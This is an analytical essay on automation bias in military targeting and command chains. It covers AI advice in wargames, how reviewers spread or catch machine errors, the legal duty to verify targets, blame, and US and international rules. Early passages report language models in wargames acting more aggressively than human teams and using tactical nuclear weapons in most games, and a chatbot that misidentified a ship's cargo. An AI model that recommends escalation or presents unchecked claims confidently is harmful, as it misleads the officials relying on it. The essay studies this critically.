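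The models and the human teams agreed on much of the overall response, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The models also simulated discussions between the players, which were of poor quality and showed what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. A staff that used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers could mistake the lack of disagreement for a sign that the plan was sound.

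The models in that study are now several generations old, so its findings about their behaviour are mainly historical. The people and the models also played separately, so no human team received a model's advice, and repeating the study with newer models would not remove that limit. The study can therefore show how the advice might have differed from the experts' own choices, but not whether the experts would have followed it.

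An earlier game at RAND, an American research organisation, did put machines and people into the same crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes players commanding forces that included autonomous systems, whose speed led to unintended escalation. This supports the concern about deliberation, but it came from a single game, and the machines were acting for the players rather than advising them.

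*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a newer study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, had no human players. Three more recent language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The games didn't reproduce the fear that real leaders feel, and no population would suffer for the models' choices. The result is a reason to distrust a model's recommendation in a nuclear crisis, but it can't be used to predict how often such a recommendation would lead to war, because a human leader could reject it.

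To measure misplaced trust, researchers would need to give some teams sound AI advice, others faulty AI advice and others none, then compare how far each escalated. They would also need to let the teams ask for more evidence, which is how officials avoided boarding the ship.

### The 2024 US–China statement

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently. This was a political statement that didn't define human control or include a way to check that either side was keeping to it.

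The statement rules out, at least in principle, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. That has some value, because a government might want such a machine if it feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. But the statement doesn't restrict what a person may rely on when deciding. If AI interpreted the satellite data, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the possible responses, and the president spent 30 seconds approving the first option, the president would still have made the decision.

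The United States had already gone somewhat further on its own. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and "informing" extends the promise to intelligence and warning. But keeping a human in the loop may not prevent misplaced trust in AI, since the analyst who asked about the ship's manifest and everyone who passed the report on were in the loop.

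American rules issued under National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 order on AI, came closer to addressing the problem. They prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless the reader was adequately warned. Gulf News says the three senators criticised the Trump administration for revoking the memorandum. The prohibition might not have covered the ship report, because the analyst had given the chatbot real intelligence, so a lawyer could argue that the report was not based "solely" on AI. A rule covering any claim first made by a chatbot would have applied more clearly.

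The 2024 statement also covers only nuclear weapons. Officers far below the president may decide whether to board a ship, and boarding one doesn't require nuclear weapons. If people had died on the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake could have started a crisis even while leaders in Washington and Beijing kept full control of their nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI advice would have to cover these earlier decisions, and it would be hard to verify because neither government is likely to let the other see which software its analysts use.

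## How do staffs and chains of command spread or catch a machine's errors?

The false report about the Chinese ship passed through several people before anyone noticed the mistake. Armed forces expect a chain of review to catch what one analyst misses, and it often does. But an extra reviewer adds little if he relies on the people before him or looks at the same screen.

### What three reviewers catch

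In a hypothetical example, software wrongly labels harmless trucks "enemy", and three reviewers must approve each label in turn before a strike. Each reviewer would catch 70% of the wrong labels alone. If they work independently, 2.7% of the wrong labels get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the second and third approve whatever the first has approved, 30% get through, the same as with a single reviewer.

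Most staffs probably fall in between. If the second and third reviewers each defer half the time and otherwise check properly, each misses 65% of the wrong labels that reach him, and 12.7% of all wrong labels get past all three reviewers.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors without deferring to anyone. Suppose 20% of the wrong labels look perfectly convincing on the display that all three reviewers use. To catch 70% of all wrong labels, each reviewer must catch 87.5% of the others. Together, the three catch almost all of the others but none of the convincing ones.

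| How the three reviewers work | Wrong labels that get through |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% |
| Second and third defer half the time | 12.7% |
| All check carefully, but 20% of errors don't show on their display | 20.2% |
| Second and third always defer | 30% |

More effort would help the reviewers who defer. Those with the poor display need a different source of information, such as a patrol report, because more effort or a fourth reviewer would do almost nothing for them.

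A longer chain also blocks more correct labels. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of correct labels, and any one of them can block a strike, together they reject about 27%. Extra approvals protect against commission errors but not omission errors, because if the software never flags a launcher, no label for it reaches the reviewers.

### Why reviewers depend on each other

People often check less when they know that someone else is checking too, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) with 36 people running a simulated chemical plant. Alongside other tasks, participants had 144 chances to check an automated system's readings against the raw data. Half worked alone, and the other half believed that a partner was checking the same readings and that only the team's result would count.

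People working alone made about 112 full checks on average, while those with a partner made about 85. At least one member of each pair checked on 125 occasions. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137, so the second person added only about half the expected gain. With so few participants, even the increase from 112 to 125 could have been due to chance.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even their combined performance was no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

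Both experiments were civilian, and the participants checked side by side. A military reviewer who sees that two people have already signed may have even more reason to check less carefully, but neither experiment tested this.

A superior's wish for speed affects every reviewer in the chain at once. If haste cut each reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 40%, 21.6% of the wrong labels would get through, even if nobody deferred to anyone. CNN gathered accounts of commanders setting aside warnings before the Minab strike, which offer some military evidence of such pressure. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, argues that time pressure leads reviewers to confirm that staff followed the procedure instead of asking whether the recommendation is right. His paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

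Several offices can also depend on the same model without knowing it. Military organisations use different AI systems, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. But a former senior US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the government's internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones. Two offices could therefore ask two differently named chatbots about a ship's cargo and get the same wrong answer from both.

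Buying models from different developers may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible reasons.

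Those correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. The paper measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. By that measure, two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without having influenced each other. The result is still a reason to doubt that two models give independent confirmation, but it comes from forecasting and is weak evidence of how often they would misread the same cargo manifest.

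### How groups reach agreement around a machine

Discussion might help catch a machine's errors, since one person can notice what another has missed. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that several American states have used. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

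The groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. Based on their chat logs, this may be because some groups started from the program's prediction and others used it to settle disagreements. Disagreement can be valuable to a staff because it is a sign that the case needs more evidence, but a group that lets the program settle it stops looking for that evidence.

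Groups whose members thought in more varied ways relied on the program less but were no more accurate. If an army mixed its review teams this way to improve decisions, the teams might only reject more of the program's advice, sometimes wrongly.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions.

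All of this evidence comes from civilian settings. Chiang's participants were strangers with no commander among them. In a headquarters, the staff could reach agreement faster if the senior officer spoke first and backed the software. If the senior officer were known to distrust it, the staff might reject good advice together.

### When people and machines share the choice

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that it is a mistake to look for a single point at which a person controls the machine. She describes agency, the capacity to decide and act, as distributed between people and machines. Each affects what the other does, and either can have more agency than the other.

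Suppose one program picks 500 clips from a day of drone video, a second labels the vehicles in them and a third ranks the labels by importance. An analyst studies the top 40, and her commander approves ten as targets. Both make real choices, but only from what remains after the programs' filtering and ranking. Other people made choices earlier, when they selected the training images and defined "important". Asking whether the commander was free to refuse the ten targets would overlook most of these earlier steps.

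Bode notes that military systems may feed their output to one another, so staff work with several connected programs at once. An analyst who distrusts the ranking may still depend on the labels used to produce it. Bode also thinks a bias towards the machine may matter less when the machine processes data than when it nominates targets. These two tasks are hard to separate in the example, because the program that picks the clips also limits which targets anyone can nominate.

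She illustrates her argument with military programmes but does not measure how far the balance has shifted. Researchers could test this in an exercise by changing a program's ranking at random and seeing how much the commander's final choices changed. If those choices followed the ranking almost exactly, the staff would be contributing little.

### Orders and thresholds set elsewhere

Staff sometimes follow a machine because policy or orders require it. Kahn and colleagues note that organisations, as well as individuals, can favour a system's output over contrary information, and their comparison of Patriot and Aegis centres on such policies. In the accounts of Lavender, officers said they were told to adopt its lists. This evidence is military, but it consists of a few cases and disputed testimony, so it can't show how much an order changes people's behaviour.

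An order not to override a machine can be a good one. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they do, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still have to monitor the launch closely.

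If the computer failed during a catapult launch and a pilot kept her hands off the stick as instructed, her obedience would not be evidence of automation bias. The question would be whether the Navy was right to trust the computer in those conditions. It has good reason to, because catapult launches vary little. An order to accept a machine's vehicle labels would need much better evidence, because the labels might be accurate on one road and poor on the next.

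A threshold can have much the same effect as an order, but it is less visible. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and Chiang's participants saw "will reoffend" for any score of 5 or more, so they couldn't distinguish a score of 5 from a score of 10. Before the discussion began, somebody else had decided how much risk was enough for that label.

The same could happen with the invented recogniser that flags 90% of enemy vehicles and 5% of others. Suppose a headquarters worries about missed launchers and lowers the score needed for an alert, and the software then flags 95% of enemy vehicles and 10% of others. Among 10,000 vehicles, of which 200 are the enemy's, false alerts rise from 490 to 980. The careful reviewer still catches 80% of them, but he now approves 196 false alerts instead of 98.

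His mistakes have doubled although he is checking as well as before, and he may not know why if nobody has told him about the new threshold. Officers' accounts of Lavender describe a changing cut-off score, which is some evidence that militaries change thresholds during a war. The effect on the reviewer here is only a calculation, but any real system whose false alerts rose this way would put the same strain on its reviewers.

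### What the next office doesn't see

A claim can seem more certain each time it moves up the chain. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a truck left a particular depot. If it did, she thinks it 80% likely that the depot belongs to the enemy, and if that is also true, 80% likely that the truck is carrying rockets. The chance that all three are true is about 51%, but if her report says only "truck carrying rockets from enemy depot", the next office may treat the claim as fact.

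AI can make this worse by presenting its answers in the same confident format whether the evidence is strong or weak. The report about the Chinese ship looked like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A warning at the top that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given officials a reason to check it sooner.

Shared displays raise a similar problem. In a hypothetical example from Vuletić, software classifies an ambiguous sensor reading as hostile movement. Once the classification appears on a dashboard, each level of command may start from it, and the original doubt disappears. The "F-14" tag on the Vincennes's large screen spread in much the same way, although a person had typed it in.

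An AI summary can also hide disagreement between people. An essay summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* describes how President Obama's advisers gave different estimates in 2011 of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, although they had seen much the same intelligence. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an AI that combines their views into a probability of 63.7%. That figure might be a reasonable average, but the president would not learn which evidence the advisers disagreed about, or whom to question.

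### Skills the whole staff can lose

Bainbridge's point about operators losing practice also applies to the people who check their work. Senior reviewers usually learned the work as junior analysts. If software takes over most of the junior work, an army's senior reviewers 10 years later may never have classified vehicles without it. They would then all catch fewer errors, as they do when rushed, but giving them more time would not solve the problem.

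The best recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Berger, Analytis and colleagues cite this study in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) when they warn that giving people AI advice may weaken their ability to judge it.

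The claim that AI erodes military analysts' skill still rests mostly on analogy. Armies could test it fairly cheaply by having analysts classify a set of images without software every few months. The tests would have to begin before the software arrived, to provide earlier scores for comparison.

### How a chain catches errors

A chain of command can bring together evidence that no single reviewer has. A higher headquarters may receive radar tracks, patrol reports and intercepts that never reach the analyst's screen. Calls to other stations ended the NORAD alarms, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a poor link to its headquarters. In both cases, catching the error depended on communication with a separate source, and rank alone would not have supplied one.

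Second reviews can also work if they are independent. Berger and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The simulation used existing judgements from ten datasets, mostly on medical images, online reviews and misinformation. In all ten, the arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

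The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the first person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received its advice directly changed their minds only 34% of the time. But when they disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly and could keep their own answer.

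Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. For every 100 cases, the independent arrangement therefore accepts about eight more correct AI answers and about four more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one, ordinary advice does better in these disagreements. For a headquarters choosing targets in a city, the ratio could easily be higher than that.

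When the first person and the AI agree, no second person checks the answer, so any mistake they share goes uncaught. A military reviewer would also have to judge without seeing the earlier answers, which is difficult if those answers are on a shared map.

Permission to dissent helps people report what they notice. After an official inquiry criticised the British government's flawed case for invading Iraq in 2003, the Ministry of Defence issued a handbook, *The Good Operation*, that encourages staff at all levels to challenge plans. The handbook is guidance, not evidence that such challenges work. The officer on the Vincennes who suspected an airliner did speak up, but the crew had no rule requiring someone to check the altitude after such a warning.

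Dissenters can be wrong too, so a staff that changes its mind whenever somebody objects is deferring to the objector instead of the machine. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B challenged the CIA's view of Soviet military power, and the agency moved its estimates towards theirs. Later evidence showed that Team B had exaggerated several Soviet capabilities.

### Operator bias or organisational failure?

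Suppose a strike hits a farmer's truck, and the log shows that an analyst approved the software's "enemy" label after 20 seconds. Automation bias could explain her approval, but so could orders to accept such labels, a 20-second limit set by her commander, or a screen that showed nothing to contradict the software. The log records her approval with a name and a time, but investigators can easily miss a decision to lower the software's threshold for that label, which someone may have made months earlier in another office.

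An investigator should first establish what the analyst could see, how long she had and what she had been told to do. She can't reasonably be blamed for ignoring the crates of vegetables if her display didn't show them. If they were in plain view and she had ten minutes, bias is a plausible explanation for her approval, though she might have had another reason.

The investigator could then show the same video to 20 comparable analysts under the conditions the original analyst worked in, mixing it with other cases so that they don't recognise it. If only three approve the label, the original analyst's judgement, training or state that day needs explaining. If 17 approve it, replacing her would probably not have prevented the strike.

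Even if 17 of 20 analysts approved the machine's wrong label, they might all share automation bias. To test for it, the investigator could give the case to similar groups and change one condition for each. If only five of 20 approve when they have ten minutes, the deadline probably caused most of the errors. If approvals fall when the screen hides a colleague's earlier approval, the analysts were deferring to the colleague. If approvals fall when the same label appears to come from a human analyst, people were trusting the label more because it came from a machine, which is much closer to automation bias.

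Past records can also help if the investigator checks what share of false alerts a reviewer rejected. The reviewer whose headquarters lowered the threshold approved twice as many false alerts as before, so a count of his mistakes would make him look careless. But he still rejected 80% of false alerts, the same share as before, which suggests that the lower threshold caused the increase.

These tests have limits. Analysts who suspect an investigation will probably check more carefully than usual, and nobody in a rerun fears that a real launcher will escape. The two causes can also be hard to separate. If a headquarters questions every rejection but never an approval, its analysts may learn to approve by habit, even when they have plenty of time. Giving them ten minutes would then make no difference, and the investigator might wrongly blame them alone. Testing analysts from a unit with different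 rules could show where the habit came from.

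## Who is responsible when a person approves what the machine proposed?

The strike killed a farmer, and someone may have broken the law even if most analysts would have approved the same wrong label. Lawyers ask whether the people behind the strike did enough to check the target. Philosophers also ask whether an officer may let a machine's judgement replace his own, and whether the person who approved the strike is the right one to blame.

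### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state.

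When Britain ratified the protocol, it took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An officer whose drone can circle a parked truck for an hour therefore has to do more to meet the duty to do what is feasible than a Patriot crew with one minute to decide.

Article 57 does not forbid using AI. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where they can use AI in making those decisions. Consulting good software could be one of the feasible steps Article 57 requires, if the software can find signs of civilian use that a hurried staff would miss.

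To verify a target, an officer has to test the machine's label against other evidence, for example by looking at the truck's load or asking for a patrol report. An officer who only reads "enemy, 94%" and clicks "approve" has not done everything feasible if he had the time and means for a further check, even if the label turns out to be right. By that standard, the 20-second checks that some Israeli officers described would be hard to defend wherever the intelligence file was available and the target could wait.

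Feasibility also depends on whose limits count. Suppose a commander gives one analyst 200 targets to check in a 10-hour day. That leaves three minutes for each, when a proper check takes 20. She may have done everything feasible for her, but the commander could have assigned seven analysts or cut the list to 30 targets. Article 57 covers the people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so he can't excuse poor checks by citing a shortage he created. A shortage he didn't create is different, for example if his headquarters is under attack and has no other analysts.

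In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025) examine decision-support software across the whole targeting cycle. A review of only the final approval would miss the commander's choice in this example and earlier decisions about which alert thresholds to set and which databases to connect.

The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. An alert that is 27% likely to be right clearly leaves doubt about the people in a truck. At 95%, two careful lawyers might disagree about whether the rule applies. If the screen shows only "enemy", the officer may not realise there is any doubt.

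### Is it wrong to defer to a machine?

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two moral failings. An analyst who confirms the machine's label for a truck without looking at the crates of vegetables is negligent, because she has exposed people to a risk that reasonable care would have avoided. If she sees the crates, judges the truck to be civilian and still confirms the label, she has paid attention but deferred to the machine's authority on a question that was hers to judge.

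If asked to justify herself, she could say only that the software is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this is a reason to trust the software, but not enough to justify killing this particular driver. They consider her mistake more troubling than the same mistake by a weapon openly given the decision, because a person was included to exercise moral judgement.

This argument seems to apply even when the label is right. If rockets are under the vegetables, the analyst has still approved an attack on people she believed to be civilians. Jovchevski and colleagues add that deference can harm the analyst herself, because someone who acts against her belief is not fully governing her own actions.

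They acknowledge that this does not describe every case. An unsure analyst can believe, without contradicting herself, that the software judges trucks better than she does. But her trust should fall if the software keeps making mistakes. If her trust never falls despite those mistakes, she may no longer be properly exercising her ability to revise her beliefs. The organisation can contribute to this. If a headquarters demands a long justification for every rejected label, its analysts may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

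The best reply is that an analyst who overrules more accurate software puts more of the people in the trucks at risk. A victim's family would take little comfort in knowing that the officer had thought for himself. Soldiers also depend on equipment whose results they can't independently confirm, such as mine detectors. Jovchevski and colleagues partly agree. They say deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they can't check in a reasonable time, or at all.

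The remaining disagreement is about an analyst who has evidence against the label. She needs to know how often the software is right about trucks that visibly carry vegetables, rather than its average accuracy. If tests have shown that it is nearly always right about those too, following it can be a considered judgement about this truck. But if nobody has tested it on such trucks, its general record is a poor reason to ignore what she can see.

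### The operator who takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control.

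Officers who approve AI-generated targets can be blamed for mistakes because their names are on the approvals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, according to Lyngaas. The statement is meant to reassure people that the military remains in control, but after a wrong strike it also directs attention to whoever approved the target and away from the people who chose the software or set the deadline.

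Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that officers took only seconds to approve names proposed by Lavender. They argue that if operators had no time to check, deaths from their errors would be examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. The main fault would then lie with the people who decided to use it that way.

But people can use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse too much. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at an American Navy jet apparently had information that he did not examine. An operator may also be the only person able to see the crates. If she expects to escape blame whenever the software is wrong, she has less reason to look.

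Elish objects to blaming people for more than they could control. That objection hardly applies to an analyst who had clear contrary evidence, ten minutes to study it and real freedom to refuse. She can be at fault for not looking at the crates even if her commander is also at fault for having praised her unit only for speed.

### Commanders and the procedures they set

A commander can cause many wrong approvals without making any himself. If he tells the reviewer in the earlier recogniser example to save time by checking only one alert in four, the reviewer approves 392 false alerts instead of 98.

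A careful reviewer would still have made a quarter of those 392 wrong approvals, so nobody could say for certain that the order caused any particular one. But the commander could have estimated beforehand that his order would add about 294 wrong approvals. He is responsible for that increase in a way the reviewer is not, unless the reviewer knew the figures and could have refused.

The law is better suited to judging single attacks. Anna Hehir, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, points out a related problem in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026). Armies must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike, so a thousand strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. Similarly, each check in the example might look reasonable while the whole procedure was reckless.

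The commander may also escape criminal liability. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them. But if the reviewer made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime to stop or punish. Additional Protocol I treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach only if it is wilful. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness but not mere negligence.

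An analyst who sincerely trusted a wrong label is therefore unlikely to be a war criminal, though her own military could still discipline her. A commander who knew that most approvals under his procedure would be wrong, and kept using it, is much closer to being reckless. The state can be responsible for a violation and owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

Commanders can fairly reply that the office that bought the software may have given them a misleading accuracy figure, that political leaders may have set them a deadline, or that a slower procedure might have led to the deaths of their own soldiers. The analyst can blame the commander, who blames headquarters, which blames the contractor, and nobody is held responsible for the strike.

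Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, recommend that the Pentagon designate in advance a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would make it harder to shift blame. But if that officer can't change the deadline, the staffing or the software's threshold, the policy will only move the blame to someone more senior who also has little control over the failure.

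### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They blame the omission on a mistaken assumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it only advises.

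They want the directive to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. They also want the military to keep logs and review the software's legality as a "means or method of warfare". Careful review at every stage would use up some of the time the software saves, and a full legal review seems excessive for a program that only translates documents. The case is much stronger for software that nominates or ranks targets, because its errors can determine whom an army attacks.

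The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, though a Military Times article of 16 September still cited the 2023 directive (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

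The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders answerable for obligations concerning free speech, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy, but does not mention checking targets. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI systems to be tested and orders a training curriculum on what AI can and can't do, which could cover automation bias.

In April the Pentagon also approved a new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Bloomberg journalists read the document, which describes an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

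If a future system began attacks itself while a person monitored it, it would be less clear who "decides upon" each attack. The duty to verify would probably fall mainly on whoever planned the operation and switched the system on, because the person monitoring it might have only seconds to intervene.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, a memo issued in January, calls for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten military AI projects were following the department's 2021 guidance on responsible AI. Most had taken at least initial steps, but four of the ten officials the GAO surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible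 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were still at an early stage. But the review does show that the guidance has little force. The GAO's Alissa Czyz said it was a memo, not a formal department instruction. The division that helps teach it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

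### International rules and British plans

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding. A state could also meet the training provision with a lecture and still give its analysts 20 seconds to review each target.

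Draft text from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons asks for training against automation bias. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

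Most countries at the UN talks wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

Even a binding treaty might not cover the case of the analyst and her truck. The treaty talks concern autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, so a state could argue that any system with human approval falls outside the treaty, however brief the approval. A narrow treaty could even encourage armies to add a hurried approval step to avoid its restrictions.

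Britain endorsed the Political Declaration and is bound by Article 57 as a party to the protocol. In its 2025 defence review, it promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control in Britain's targeting plans and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. That failure would make automation bias difficult to investigate, because the ministry can't tell which approvals were mistakes if it doesn't know whom its strikes killed.

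### Oversight after Minab

The US military had been building a system for preventing and investigating civilian harm. It planned to place specialists inside targeting teams, and in 2022 Congress required a centre to support the work. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described these efforts as largely "inactive". Current and former staff said the programme had lost about 90% of its people by the time of the Minab strike, according to Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). Ten Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth for current staffing figures and the reason his department had not cooperated with the inspector general's inquiry.

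These cuts matter in judging what was feasible. An officer can't be blamed for not consulting a civilian-harm specialist if none was available. But the department had such specialists and chose to remove them, so its leaders would find it harder to argue that a fuller check was impossible. They could still argue that the specialists would not have found the error.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission can draw attention to a problem but can't pass legislation. According to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the hearing's scope explicitly included decision-support systems, and its witnesses came from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control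 of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether and when people reviewed AI output in the Iran war, and whether anyone had verified the school as a target (Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed further questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. "Did a human verify this target?" is a weak question by itself, because an official could truthfully answer yes if someone had clicked "approve". Congress would learn more by asking what that person had looked at, and for how long.

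### Records of who saw what

Determining who is responsible depends on what the military recorded. When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir. Yet a Central Command official had said publicly that machine learning helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. If the military can't tell which strikes used the software, it can't investigate whether someone trusted it too much.

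An approval with a name and a time is not enough. Different records would help to establish different people's responsibility.

| Record | What it could establish | Whose conduct it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as it appeared, including any label and score | Whether contrary evidence was visible | The analyst and the display's designers |
| Files opened, and for how long | Whether anyone looked at other evidence | The analyst |
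| Orders, deadlines and the number of targets assigned | Whether a proper check was feasible | The commander |
| Warnings shown, and who dismissed them | Who knew that the information might be wrong | Whoever dismissed them |
| Software version, alert threshold and age of the data | Whether someone had made errors more likely | Headquarters and the developer |
| Later findings about who or what the strike hit | Whether the military knew its error rate | Commanders and senior officials |

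Suppose two analysts each approve a wrong label after 20 seconds. The first had 15 minutes and could have opened a clear picture of the crates, but looked only at the label. The second had to finish 300 targets in two hours, an average of 24 seconds each, and her screen showed no crates. A log of only names and times would make them look equally careless. Records that also showed how much time and what images each analyst had would support blaming the first analyst and questioning the second analyst's commander.

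Incomplete logging can therefore make the moral crumple zone worse. If the system records an analyst's every click but nobody keeps the order that set her deadline, investigators will have much better evidence against her than against her commander. A record of which screens displayed the disputed warnings before the Minab strike, and who set them aside, could also help investigators distinguish commanders who accepted a known risk from junior staff who never heard of it.

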